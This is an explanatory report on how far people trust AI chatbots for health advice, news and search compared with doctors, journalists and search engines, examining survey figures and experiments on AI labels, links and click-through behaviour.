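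Seeing a health professional use a chatbot may make people more comfortable with it. Of the people who had not knowingly seen this happen in a consultation, 55% said they would feel uncomfortable and 24% comfortable. Among the 8% who had, 28% were uncomfortable and 54% comfortable. The second group had only 171 people, though, and doctors may be more open about using a chatbot with patients they think won't mind.

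### The 56% that changed sides

Two figures from KFF's reports look like a dramatic change in confidence. In June 2024, Presiado and colleagues found that 56% of American adults were *not* confident that they could tell true from false in information from AI chatbots. In May 2026, KFF found that 56% *were* confident that they could do so with health information from AI tools or chatbots.

On a comparable basis, the share who were confident rose from 42% in 2024 to 56% in 2026. But the 2024 question covered chatbot information on any subject, while the 2026 question covered only health information and advice. The wording also changed from "AI chatbots" to "AI tools or chatbots". KFF repeated its 2024 question on how often people use AI for health, and its published questionnaire prints the earlier results beside that question but none beside the confidence question. Confidence may well have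 grown, but these two polls can't show that it did.

Even a real increase in confidence would not mean that people trusted chatbots more, because someone who thinks chatbots are usually wrong about medicine could be very confident of spotting the errors. In the same 2026 poll, 61% were confident that they could tell true from false health information on social media, a higher share than for AI, even though social media had the worst accuracy ratings in Pew's survey. The figure for information from a doctor was 80%.

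### Why people ask a chatbot about their health

Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old in Mesquite, Texas, who takes weight-loss injections, asks ChatGPT about her symptoms instead of calling her doctor. She uses it "for anything that I'm experiencing" (AP, 2026).

Americans most often say they use AI for health information because it is fast. In KFF's March 2026 poll, 65% of people who had used AI for health in the past year called wanting quick or immediate information a major reason. The poll also found that 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, 36% felt more comfortable looking up health questions privately, and 28% had received test results before they could discuss them with anyone.

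Only 18% said a major reason for using a chatbot was that they thought its information was as reliable as a provider's. Another 47% called this a minor reason, which suggests that many users want a good enough answer but go to a chatbot because it is quick. The results were similar in Britain, where people who had used a chatbot for health were asked for their top three reasons. Convenience was chosen by 46% and curiosity by 45%, while 39% had been unsure whether their concern was serious enough for a general practitioner (GP), or family doctor. Only 14% chose the quality of the advice.

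Some people use AI because they have trouble getting to a doctor. In KFF's poll, 19% of users said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a provider, and 18% said it was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% gave the second reason, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. Raynes and Maese report that in Gallup's late 2025 survey of recent users, 32% of those in households earning less than $24,000 a year had used AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those in households earning $180,000 or more.

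Among all recent users, 14% said they were unable to pay for a doctor's visit, while HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports that 27% did not want to pay for one. Another 21% turned to AI because a provider had dismissed or ignored them. Most of the reasons in these surveys concern time, money or privacy, but this one is a complaint about doctors. It may be the closest these polls come to showing that some people use chatbots because they trust doctors less.

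Lack of insurance explains only part of the demand. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* cites KFF figures showing that 40% of uninsured people had used AI for physical or mental health, compared with 31% of insured people. The gap was wider for mental health alone, at 30% versus 14%. In Britain, where seeing an NHS GP is free, long waits are a more common obstacle than cost. A quarter of those who had asked a chatbot about health said they were waiting too long for NHS services, and 11% said private alternatives cost too much.

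### Do chatbots replace doctors or supplement them?

People mostly use chatbots to supplement doctors, though a sizeable minority of users say they have skipped professional advice. In Gallup's survey, 59% of recent users said they used AI to do their own research before seeing a doctor, and 56% said they did so afterwards. 46% of users said AI had made them more confident in talking to a provider. Gallup also grouped Americans by the sources they combine, and found that AI use was most common in a group, about a quarter of adults, that also consults doctors, medical websites, friends and family.

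In a KFF survey, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Among those who had used it for mental health, 42% said they followed up with a mental health professional.

This pattern is odd because people seem to trust AI least on mental health. Health Populi reports that 23% of American adults trust it for reliable mental health information, compared with a third for physical health, and therapy was the task for which Britons most strongly preferred a human. The most likely explanation is that therapists are expensive and hard to find, and that some people find it easier to type about their troubles than to talk about them. Some people probably also wanted only simple advice, such as a tip for getting to sleep.

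People who don't see a doctor after asking a chatbot haven't necessarily replaced one, since many questions about diet or a mild cold never needed a doctor. To measure replacement, a pollster has to find out what people would have done without the chatbot. King's College London came closer to this by asking about AI use "instead of" and "in addition to" professional help. Of the whole British public, 15% had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or other NHS service, and 25% had used one in addition to doing so. People could choose both answers. For mental health support, each share was 10%.

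Of the people who had used AI for health, 21% said they had at least once decided against seeking professional advice because of something a chatbot said. That is roughly 9% of the British public. Some of them will have been right to skip it, but the survey doesn't show how many. In the same group, 76% said a chatbot had encouraged them to seek professional advice.

In the United States, 14% of Gallup respondents who had recently used AI for health said its advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past 30 days. Gallup projects this to about 14 million adults, which is hard to reconcile with its other results. If a quarter of some 270 million adults had used AI for health and 14% of them had skipped a visit, the total would be closer to 9 million, so the percentage is safer to quote.

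Ohio State Wexner Medical Center reports that 51% of adults used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a medical professional. That is unlikely to be right as a share of all adults, because about a month later KFF found that only 32% had used AI for health at all in the past year. The 51% more plausibly describes people who already use AI, and each respondent had to decide what counted as "important".

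In KFF's poll, 21% of all Americans aged 18 to 29 had asked AI about their physical health and not followed up with a provider, about twice the share among older adults. Among AI users, they were also the most likely to have no regular doctor or be unable to get an appointment, so some of them may otherwise have had no advice at all.

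## Do people trust chatbots or journalists more for news?

People trust the news more than they trust chatbots for news, but the gap is much smaller than the one between doctors and chatbots on health, mainly because trust in news is so low. In early 2026, 37% of people across 48 markets trusted most news most of the time, and 20% trusted news from AI chatbots.

The University of Oxford's Reuters Institute surveyed 97,520 people online for its 2026 Digital News Report, about 2,000 in each market (nearly always a country). The Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that 10% use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. This counts standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, not AI summaries in search. Only 1% in the same survey call a chatbot their main source of news, according to the Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots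 for news* (2026).

The 20% figure mostly reflects the views of people who don't use chatbots for news, because only a tenth of the public does. Trust in news from chatbots is 44% among users and 17% among non-users. The growth in use from 7% to 10% would by itself have raised average trust by less than one point.

Comparing the users' 44% with the public's 37% doesn't show that users trust chatbots more than journalism. Chatbot users are unusually keen on news, and trust in news has held up better among keen followers than among everyone else, so users' own trust in news is probably above 37%. The 37% is also a poor measure of trust in journalists, because it includes whatever people count as news, such as what they see on social media. Only 22% trust news on social media, whereas trust in the most widely used news brands is holding up better than trust in news overall.

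### Lowest in Britain, highest in South Korea

In Britain, 4% of people use chatbots for news each week and 6% trust their answers, both the lowest of any market, while 30% trust most news. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Publishing trends for 2026* that 6% of people in the United States use chatbots for news and 25% trust most news. Use didn't grow over the year in either country, or in France or Germany, but it doubled to 14% in South Korea and to 12% in Greece.

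Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe. People there were already more likely to get news through social media, search engines or aggregators than directly from a newspaper or broadcaster. People who read headlines on a portal have less of a habit to change than people who open the BBC website every morning.

In markets where people trust chatbots more for news, they also tend to use them more. The Reuters Institute found this relationship considerably stronger than the one for social media. Its explanation is that people often come across news on social media while doing something else, but have to decide to ask a chatbot for it. That is plausible, but using chatbots could also lead people to trust them.

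### A rival to journalism, and a judge of it

Asking a follow-up question about a story is the most common use of chatbots for news. Across 45 markets, 42% of users do this, 35% ask for the latest news, 34% ask for a summary, 33% ask how reliable a news source is, and 30% ask the chatbot to make a story easier to understand. Summaries are the most common request in Canada and the UK, while people in South Korea and Taiwan mostly ask for the latest news.

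Their reasons are similar. The most common is wanting more depth or explanation (42%), followed by speed (39%). About a third want to combine stories from several outlets or translate news into their own language.

These uses affect journalism differently. A man who reads that interest rates have gone up and asks a chatbot what this means for his mortgage still relies on a journalist for the story. If he asks for the morning's headlines, the chatbot competes with the newspaper he might have opened. If he asks whether that newspaper is reliable, the answer could affect for years how much he believes its reporting, including stories he reads without a chatbot.

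News organisations will find it hard to compete with chatbots at assessing news sources. The Reuters Institute points out that readers may be sceptical of publishers' assessments because publishers have an interest in the outcome. Chatbot companies also have an interest, since they compete with publishers for readers, but readers may think less about it. For now, only about 3% of the public (a third of 10%) uses chatbots to assess news sources.

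### Americans rate both in the same poll

The most direct comparison comes from the Media Insight Project's *The Evolving News Landscape* (2026), a survey by the AP-NORC polling centre, the American Press Institute and two universities. In February 2026, the project asked 1,092 adults and 1,009 teenagers how much confidence they had in the news and information they got from four kinds of source. The last three columns leave out people who said they didn't get news from that source.

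| Source | Great deal of confidence, everyone | Great deal, users | Only some, users | Hardly any, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local news | 17% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| National news | 14% | 17% | 55% | 28% |
| Independent creators and influencers | 7% | 9% | 57% | 34% |
| AI chatbots | 5% | 10% | 50% | 41% |

Among the public as a whole, chatbots rank last in trust as a news source, partly because 48% said they didn't get news from them. People who do get news from chatbots trust them about as much as they trust influencers, but less than national news, and 41% of these users have hardly any confidence in them.

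That 41% is probably too high for people who actually get news from chatbots. Elsewhere in the survey, 67% said they never do, so more than a third of the "users" in the table had, by their own account, never used a chatbot for news. If they resemble other non-users, their ratings lowered the chatbots' score.

The survey is also broader than the Digital News Report because it covers "news and information". In the survey, 24% got news and information from chatbots at least weekly, four times the Reuters Institute's American figure for news. Some of them may have been looking up things other than news, such as a recipe or a bus timetable.

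The Media Insight Project also asked people to choose the one source that best verifies facts and gets them right. Local news got 32%, national news 31%, creators 22% and chatbots 10%. Chatbots got 11% on treating all sides fairly. Asking for only one choice can understate trust in chatbots, because a person who considers them a close second counts the same as one who thinks they are useless.

### Trust in ChatGPT, and trust in its answers

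A separate series of Reuters Institute surveys covers generative AI and news in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. The polling firm YouGov questions about 2,000 people online in each country, using quotas instead of random selection. Across the six countries, weekly use of AI for news rose from 3% in 2024 to 6% in 2025 and 9% in 2026. Most of the increase between 2024 and 2025 came from Japan and Argentina.

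The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 29% of people in its 2025 survey said they trusted ChatGPT, compared with 18% for Google's Gemini and 12% each for Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI. In every country surveyed except Argentina, fewer people trusted ChatGPT than trusted the news. The UK was the only country where more people distrusted ChatGPT than trusted it.

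These figures partly reflect how well known ChatGPT is. Between 21% and 32% of people, depending on the country, hadn't heard of it, which is different from distrusting it. Among those who had heard of it, trust would be roughly 40%. The question was also about ChatGPT in general rather than its news, so someone who trusts it to fix a spreadsheet could count as trusting it. Across the six countries, only about 17% actively distrusted it, and more than half had no firm view or hadn't heard of it.

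Users rate the answers they get much more highly. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries, including the newly added Australia, Finland and Norway. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 72% of those who used AI for news trusted it, close to the figures for factual questions (75%) and advice (76%).

The Digital News Report had put trust among users at 44% about seven months earlier. Trust is unlikely to have risen 28 points, to 72%, in that time. The two surveys covered different countries, and, as in the health polls, people may have rated the answers they got more highly than chatbots as a category. The 72% figure is better evidence that users were satisfied than that trust was rising.

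Even satisfied users seldom choose AI because they think it is more reliable. In the 2026 survey, 64% gave faster and easier answers as a main reason for using it and 56% cited the ability to interact with it, but only 21% said they got more reliable information from it than from other sources. Simon concludes that trust isn't central to why people rely on AI. The Digital News Report, however, found a strong relationship between trust and use. These findings can both be true if people need some trust before they will ask a chatbot about the news, and then go back to it because it is quick.

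### The comfort gap

People are less comfortable with news the more AI is used to produce it. In the 2025 survey, 62% were comfortable with news made entirely by a human journalist, and 43% with news made mostly by a human with some help from AI. This fell to 21% for news made mostly by AI with some human oversight, and 12% for news made entirely by AI. The Reuters Institute calls this the "comfort gap". It appeared in all six countries, though it was smaller in Japan and Argentina.

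More than half of respondents were happy for AI to correct spelling and grammar (55%) or translate an article (53%), but only 19% were comfortable with an artificial presenter or author. In the 2024 survey, people were more comfortable with AI in arts and lifestyle coverage than in politics.

Wider use of generative AI hasn't closed the gap in comfort between AI-made and human-made news. Weekly use in the six countries rose from 34% to 51% between 2025 and 2026. Over the same period, comfort with news made entirely by AI stayed at 12%, while comfort with human-made news rose to 67%, according to fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a set of online research notes on the survey. Comfort with human-made news was 58% in 2024. The three new countries may account for some of the latest increase, but people do not seem to be getting used to automated journalism.

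Most users trust a chatbot's account of the day's news, even though it is also written entirely by AI. One explanation is that people expect AI in a newsroom to save the publisher money and give readers a worse product, whereas someone who asks a chatbot saves their own time and can ask again if the answer is poor. When asked in 2025 about news made mostly by AI, more people expected it to be cheaper to produce than more expensive, by 39 points, and more expected it to be less trustworthy than more trustworthy, by 19 points. Similarly, people are more willing to consult AI about their health themselves than to have a doctor rely on it.

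### Looking up candidates and ballot questions

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, 21% of American adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). That is more than three times the share who use chatbots for news in a given week.

The two figures are compatible. An election is a single event that people prepare for over months, and AP-NORC's figure includes people who only planned to use AI. "AI" can also include summaries in search results. Many people may not think of looking up a ballot question as getting news. A voter facing an obscure proposal on water bonds may find little reporting on it, and then the alternative to a chatbot is the official leaflet or a guess.

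The 21% figure therefore shows interest in AI as a source of political information, but it does not show whether voters believed the answers or changed their vote because of them.

### Is distrust of the news driving people to chatbots?

Most of the evidence suggests that disillusioned readers are not leaving journalists for AI, even though trust in news has fallen while chatbot use has grown.

People who follow the news closely are more likely to use chatbots for it. Among "news lovers", the Reuters Institute's term for the most frequent and interested news consumers, 18% use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. News lovers make up 38% of chatbot news users but only 22% of the public. Use is also above average on the far left (16%) and far right (15%), which the Reuters Institute attributes to greater interest in news.

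Distrust of journalists does not seem to make people turn to AI. Trust in news fell by five points in both the UK and the US in the year to early 2026, but the use of chatbots for news did not rise in either country. In the US, the Media Insight Project found that 22% of Democrats but only 9% of Republicans had a great deal of confidence in national news, yet the parties did not differ significantly in their confidence in chatbots.

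Still, 62% of chatbot news users are not news lovers, and some of them may well have given up on newspapers. The most suggestive case is Greece, where at least 60% of people sometimes or often avoid the news, only 14% of those on the political left trust it, and the use of chatbots for news doubled in a year. In Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low, and in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, asking a chatbot to evaluate a news source is one of the more popular uses. Distrust may lead people there to check the news with a chatbot while they continue to read it.

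The way people get news may also affect how much they trust it. The Reuters Institute argues that average trust in news falls as people get more of it through social media, video networks and chatbots, because they trust news less when they find it there. Chatbots can't have contributed much to this decline so far, since so few people use them as their main news source, but their effect would grow if more people did.

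People who use AI for information say they now use news outlets less, but Simon reports that they have cut back more on search engines. A wish for quicker answers would explain both declines, while anger at journalists wouldn't explain the larger drop in search use.

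## Do people trust chatbots or search engines more?

In experiments, people trust AI answers and search results about equally, with perhaps a slight preference for search. The difference is far smaller than the gap in trust between chatbots and doctors. It is also harder to measure, because search engines now show AI-written answers.

### How much of search is now AI?

For *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Li and Aral ran 11,372 real queries through Google in each of seven countries in late 2024 to see how often an AI summary appeared. Summaries appeared for 56% of general knowledge queries and 51% of health queries, but only 5% of shopping queries. They also appeared for 49% of queries phrased as questions, but only 4% of searches for a particular website.

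Those queries came from public datasets, and many ordinary searches don't trigger a summary. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) found that 18% of real searches in March 2025 produced one. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) found a share of 42% in early 2026 among desktop users recruited online. The two groups differ, but some of the increase is probably real.

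More people see AI text in search results than seek it out. Of the 900 American adults in Pew's study, 58% ran at least one Google search that produced an AI summary during the month studied. Only 13% visited a generative AI tool's website, according to Thubron in *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*.

This makes survey answers about "search" hard to interpret. People who say they trust Google but not AI may have read AI summaries and thought of them as Google. Agarwal and Sen hid the summaries from some participants for two weeks, and more than 95% of that group either noticed no change or weren't sure. People who can't tell when the summaries are gone probably can't exclude them when a pollster asks how much they trust search.

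### The same words, with and without the AI label

An experiment can avoid this problem by keeping the text the same and changing only what people think it is. Li and Aral did this in March and April 2024 with 4,927 American adults. They collected Google's AI answers to nine queries, five about policy disputes such as gun control and four about topics such as how often adults need vaccines. They then randomly assigned participants to six groups.

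One group saw the plain AI answers and knew that AI had written them. Another saw the same words laid out as a "featured snippet", the box in which Google quotes a web page above its results. Li and Aral told this group that the text did not come from AI. The other four groups saw AI answers with links to sources, coloured highlighting, ratings from other users, or an explanation of how AI search works.

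After each answer, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the bias score and averaged the five scores. They also asked whether participants would share the answer with an interested friend. The table shows the differences in points, with an asterisk beside those that chance could easily explain.

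| Comparison | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Search label instead of AI label | +0.04* | +0.14 |
| AI answer with links instead of without | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| One bad link instead of all good links | −0.02* | −0.01* |
| Highlighting instead of none | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Only doubtful claims highlighted, instead of doubtful and supported ones | −0.34 | −0.49 |
| Low user ratings instead of high ones | −0.21 | −0.29 |
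| Explanation of AI search instead of none | −0.01* | +0.01* |

Li and Aral conclude that people trust AI search less than ordinary search, but the difference is only 0.04 of a point. It is barely statistically significant in their main test, which treats all 44,343 ratings as independent even though each person gave nine. When they checked this result by shuffling the group assignments at random 500 times, about 27% of the shuffles produced a difference at least as large. The effect on sharing was bigger and passed the same check. The AI label therefore made people a little less willing to share an answer, but it may not have reduced their trust in it.

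The experiment also tested only part of what people might trust about a search engine, because participants in the "search" group couldn't scan a page of results and choose a familiar website.

Inflation was the only topic on which the AI label clearly lowered trust. Google's answer about inflation was partly wrong because it included tax cuts and higher government spending, which are remedies for deflation. People who knew that AI had written the answer may have read it more suspiciously, but with nine topics, one could also stand out by chance.

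Links raised trust by about twice as much as the search label did. Google's real summaries come with links, so the small penalty for the AI label may disappear in practice. In seven of the nine answers, Li and Aral sometimes replaced a working link with one that was broken or irrelevant, and trust hardly changed. Even people who got a bad link in their first answer, when they were clicking most, became no more suspicious. This shows that people miss a single bad link, but not that they would accept an answer in which every source was invented.

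Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI is confident or not, but no group saw only confident claims highlighted. Participants saw either doubtful claims highlighted in orange, or doubtful claims in orange and supported ones in green. If the two versions appeared about equally often, the published averages imply that the orange-only version caused nearly all of the drop in trust. Orange marked claims that other online sources contradicted, so it was sensible for readers to trust those answers less.

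College graduates, people who had worked in technology, frequent users of AI and Republicans trusted the AI answers more than other participants did. Links affected trust most among people without a degree, people outside the technology industry and Democrats. The explanation of AI search had no overall effect on trust, but raised it among people who had never used generative AI.

The sample matched the population on gender and ethnicity but not on education or age. Two-thirds had a college degree, and only 9% were 65 or older, compared with 22% of American adults. Since graduates trusted AI more, the public as a whole might prefer search by a larger margin.

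### What happens when people use the tools themselves?

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had people look up information themselves instead of reading labelled answers. In spring 2023, they asked 90 Americans to choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business by working out which had more cargo space relative to its length. Some used a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing. The others used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which replied in sentences but could not hold a conversation.

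| Result | AI tool | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Correct choices, four easy tasks | 95% | 92% |
| Correct choices, one hard task | 47% | 93% |
| Rating of the overall experience, out of 5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

The hard task involved a Toyota 4Runner, whose cargo space GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong. About half of the AI group chose the wrong car as a result. Yet the two groups rated their results as almost equally reliable. Nobody who received a wrong answer asked again. Most of them had pasted in the question and accepted the reply, an approach that had worked well enough on the earlier tasks.

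People rated their trust in the two tools equally, despite a 46-point difference in accuracy on the task where it mattered which one they trusted. Their trust was clearly poorly calibrated, so comparing the tools by stated trust can be misleading.

In a second experiment, with 120 people and the older GPT-3 model, Spatharioti and colleagues highlighted figures in red when the model had given them a low probability. Accuracy on the hard task rose from 26% without highlighting to 53% with red alone, and to 58% with red for doubtful figures and green for the rest. Many participants asked a second question after seeing the red. Their ratings of the model's reliability dropped slightly, but the drop could be due to chance. A designer who looked only at Li and Aral's trust scores might remove highlighting even though it could be stopping people from acting on mistakes.

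*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reviews several other experiments that used more modern tools and a wider range of tasks. In one, people who used ChatGPT to choose among options visited fewer websites than people who used Google, and did about as well. In another, which compared Bing Chat with Bing's ordinary search over 24 tasks, people were more satisfied with the chatbot and felt more successful, but performed no better. An early comparison found that people trusted ChatGPT more than Google, even though ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent.

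These results lean towards chatbots, while Li and Aral's lean slightly towards search engines. Both could be right, because people may trust an answer a little less when told that AI wrote it, but more when it is direct and fluent.

Speed and accuracy also don't measure how much people learn. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* takes its headline from a finding by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun. This hardly matters for choosing an SUV, because the buyer needs two measurements and some division. It would matter more to someone deciding whether to try a new diet, who might need to know where experts disagree.

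### Do people check when they can do both?

Most of these experiments gave people either a chatbot or a search engine, but people at home have both. Yazan and colleagues therefore let 199 participants use whatever they liked. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen, and three of the chatbot's answers were wrong. For example, the chatbot might name the Anopheles mosquito as the single man-eating animal that had killed the most people, when the correct answer was a tigress from Champawat in India. A browser extension recorded every page that participants visited.

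People still accepted wrong answers from chatbots when they could easily check them on the web. Some checked almost everything, including correct answers, and others never saw a reason to check. Whether they checked depended more on the person, particularly how much they already trusted chatbots, than on the answer. People also agreed more with a wrong chatbot when it was warm and friendly than when it was neutral.

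People who consulted another AI tool got more questions right, while those who used web search did not. This is only a correlation, so the people who asked a second AI may already have been better at this kind of task. The questions were also obscure and paid ten pence each, which gave people little incentive to look hard.

The way a chatbot displays its sources can affect how people use them. In *Seeing to Think* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 people wrote short essays on policy questions with an AI from the company Perplexity that searches the web and cites what it finds. When answers contained many citations, people who saw the sources in a sidebar beside the text scored higher on critical thinking than people who saw other layouts. But everyone had to cite at least four sources to finish the task, which few people looking up a symptom have to do.

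### How often do people click through to a source?

Clicks are a more direct measure than ratings. Two studies have recorded them in ordinary browsing. Pew tracked what its 900 participants did right after each Google search in March 2025. Agarwal and Sen counted every click to an outside website that followed a search in early 2026.

| Measure | With AI summary | Without AI summary |
|---|---|---|
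| Pew: clicked an ordinary result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Pew: clicked a source in the summary | 1% of visits | |
| Pew: ended the browsing session | 26% of visits | 16% of visits |
| Agarwal and Sen: clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Agarwal and Sen: searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

Pew's comparison can't show on its own that summaries reduce clicks, because Google doesn't add them at random. In that study, 60% of searches beginning with a word like "who" or "why" produced a summary, against 8% of searches of one or two words. Somebody who types "who won the 1966 World Cup" wants one fact and might not have clicked on a result even without a summary. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the same data, controlling for the length and form of each query and for each person's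 habits. They found that the differences in clicking remained, but they caution that the data still can't establish cause.

Agarwal and Sen's experiment tested the effect of the summaries by randomly assigning people to see Google as usual or with the summaries removed. The table covers only searches for which Google had produced a summary. On searches without one, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected. In a later account, Agarwal and Sen report that the summaries reduced clicks by 39.8%, which means fewer visits to publishers' sites, and that links inside the summaries received about 8% of all clicks.

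Summaries explain only some of the searches that end without a click, since people clicked nothing in 54% of these searches even with the summaries hidden. According to an analysis by the research firm SparkToro, cited in UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, as many as 68% of all American Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a visit to a public website.

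The main evidence on chatbots is what people say they do. Across 27 markets, the Reuters Institute found that 4% of respondents always or often click through to news sources from chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines. The gap mostly reflects how few people use chatbots for news. Only 9% of respondents do, so about four in nine of those users say they always or often click through. The rate would be the same for search engines if about 43% of respondents used them for news.

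People probably overstate how often they check, whether they use chatbots or search engines. The reasons they give for clicking through may be more useful. Among those who click through from chatbots, 51% want more detail, compared with 59% for search. Chatbot users are more likely to say they want to verify the news or find out about its source. So at least for news, some chatbot users still see the answer as something to check.

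### Where do people start?

There are few good figures on where people start looking for information. The Reuters Institute found that 24% of people who use chatbots for news do so because a chatbot is the first place they go for most things. That is about 2% of the public, but it excludes people who start with a chatbot for other subjects and never use it for news. UCLA Anderson Review also describes a link between starting to use chatbots and searching the web less.

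Whether people prefer chatbots or web search can depend on the task. In interviews for *Sword and Shield* (2025), a study of how people use chatbots to deal with disinformation, some participants preferred the web for checking facts because they could go to news articles or official statistics. Participants were more divided about background reading, and one found the web overwhelming and liked the chatbot's shorter answers.

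Few people seem ready to give up search results altogether. Agarwal and Sen sent a third group of 295 people to Google's AI Mode, a chatbot, every time they searched. Many dropped out or installed software to get around it. Those who stayed rated their satisfaction, the quality of information and the ease of finding it between 2.9 and 3.2 out of 5, compared with about 4 in the other groups. They trusted AI-generated information nearly as much as everyone else did, so distrust doesn't explain the low ratings. A chatbot is poorly suited to tasks like reaching a bank's website, and people who had chosen AI Mode themselves would probably have liked it more.

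### Trust, convenience or a question already answered?

Someone who reads an AI summary and leaves without clicking may trust it, be in a hurry, or have a question too minor to check. A person looking up how long to boil an egg can stop at the summary without having any opinion of AI.

Agarwal and Sen's results best fit the explanation that people click fewer links because AI summaries are convenient. The summaries reduced clicks only when they were at the top of the page. When they were lower down, people clicked 0.68 links per search with the summary and 0.69 without it. If trust were the main reason, the lower summaries would probably have reduced clicks too, because people who wanted the AI's answer could have scrolled down to it. However, Google may put summaries lower for different kinds of query, so position might not fully explain the difference.

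A small experiment with an academic search engine had similar results. The 30 participants in *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) rated the AI summaries 4.8 out of 7 for reliability, the lowest of five ratings, and 5.7 for length. Half still preferred having the summaries, eight preferred not having them, and seven had no preference.

But trust may play some part. Agarwal and Sen asked people how much they trusted AI-generated information before the experiment began. People with high trust clicked 0.10 fewer links per search than the rest when summaries were shown, and 0.02 fewer when summaries were hidden. This is consistent with trusting people being more willing to stop at the summary, but the difference between these gaps was small enough that it could be due to chance. Comfort with AI tools showed a similar pattern that was just strong enough to rule out chance. The two estimates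 are too close to show that comfort matters and trust doesn't.

People also showed little sign of missing the summaries. Those who had them hidden made about as many searches and were just as satisfied with Google. They seem to have found what they needed by clicking on links instead.

Trust may matter more for what people believe after reading an AI summary than for whether they click a link. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), participants saw search results with or without an AI summary that stressed either the benefits or the harms of an issue. Among people who trusted AI more, summaries stressing benefits shifted attitudes and intentions, while those stressing harms shifted intentions and support for policies. The summaries had no clear effect on these outcomes among people with little trust in AI. Browsing logs may not show whether a summary persuaded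 a reader.

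## Does it matter whether people know that AI wrote the answer?

It does, but usually only a little. People often rate an AI's text as highly as an expert's, or higher, when they don't know who wrote it, but they tend to trust the same text slightly less when AI is named as the author. Researchers can therefore find a preference for either the chatbot or the expert, depending on whether they tell participants who wrote each answer.

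### Two kinds of experiment

Suppose researchers have a doctor's answer and a chatbot's answer to a question about heartburn. In a label experiment, they show everyone the same one of these answers, but tell half the participants that a doctor wrote it and the other half that an AI did. This notice is called a source label. Since everyone reads the same words, any difference in the ratings comes from the label. In a blind comparison, the researchers show both answers without saying who wrote them, so participants judge them by the text alone.

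*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that label experiments can't estimate the effect of the real author, because the real author is always the same. Blind comparisons can measure that effect, but they can't show how people react to being told who wrote an answer. In ordinary life the two effects occur together, because someone who asks ChatGPT instead of a doctor gets a different answer and also knows where it came from.

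Experiments use different rating scales, so researchers often report Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

### What does the AI label cost?

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments in which 2,280 people received the same four pieces of medical advice, on topics such as acid reflux and quitting smoking. The researchers told a third of them that the advice came from a doctor, a third that it came from an AI chatbot, and a third that it came from a doctor working with AI. The first experiment had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities. The second had 1,230 Britons who matched the population on age, gender and ethnicity.

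In the first experiment, people rated the advice as more reliable (*d* = 0.28) and more empathetic (*d* = 0.27) under the doctor's name than under the AI label. A gap of 0.28 means a random person from the doctor group would rate the advice higher than a random person from the AI group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. People found the advice equally easy to understand under either label.

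People marked the advice down as much when the label mentioned both a doctor and AI as when it mentioned AI alone. Yet the joint label was the only accurate one of the three, because ChatGPT had drafted the advice and a doctor had edited it.

In the second experiment, people were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI was involved (*d* of at least 0.31). But when given the chance, 19.3% of the doctor group, 18.5% of the AI group and 22.9% of the combined group saved a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice, and chance could easily explain these differences. Saving a link requires no commitment, so it shows curiosity about the tool more than willingness to act on its advice.

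Labeling advice as AI-written also lowered its ratings in a more recent American experiment. In July 2025, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg showed health advice to 1,502 adults from an online panel, attributing it to a human nurse, ChatGPT or an "AI nurse" described as trained on medical data (*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, 2026). Participants rated its credibility at 3.53 out of 5 when it was attributed to the human nurse, 3.21 for ChatGPT and 3.13 for the AI nurse, so the claim of medical training apparently did not increase trust.

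The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Some participants read advice that most people would expect, such as cutting saturated fat to lower cholesterol. Others read accurate but surprising advice, such as eating full-fat dairy and fewer carbohydrates. The surprising advice scored 0.34 lower on credibility, similar to the penalty for the AI label. Surprise had nearly twice as large an effect as the AI label on whether participants thought the patient should follow the advice.

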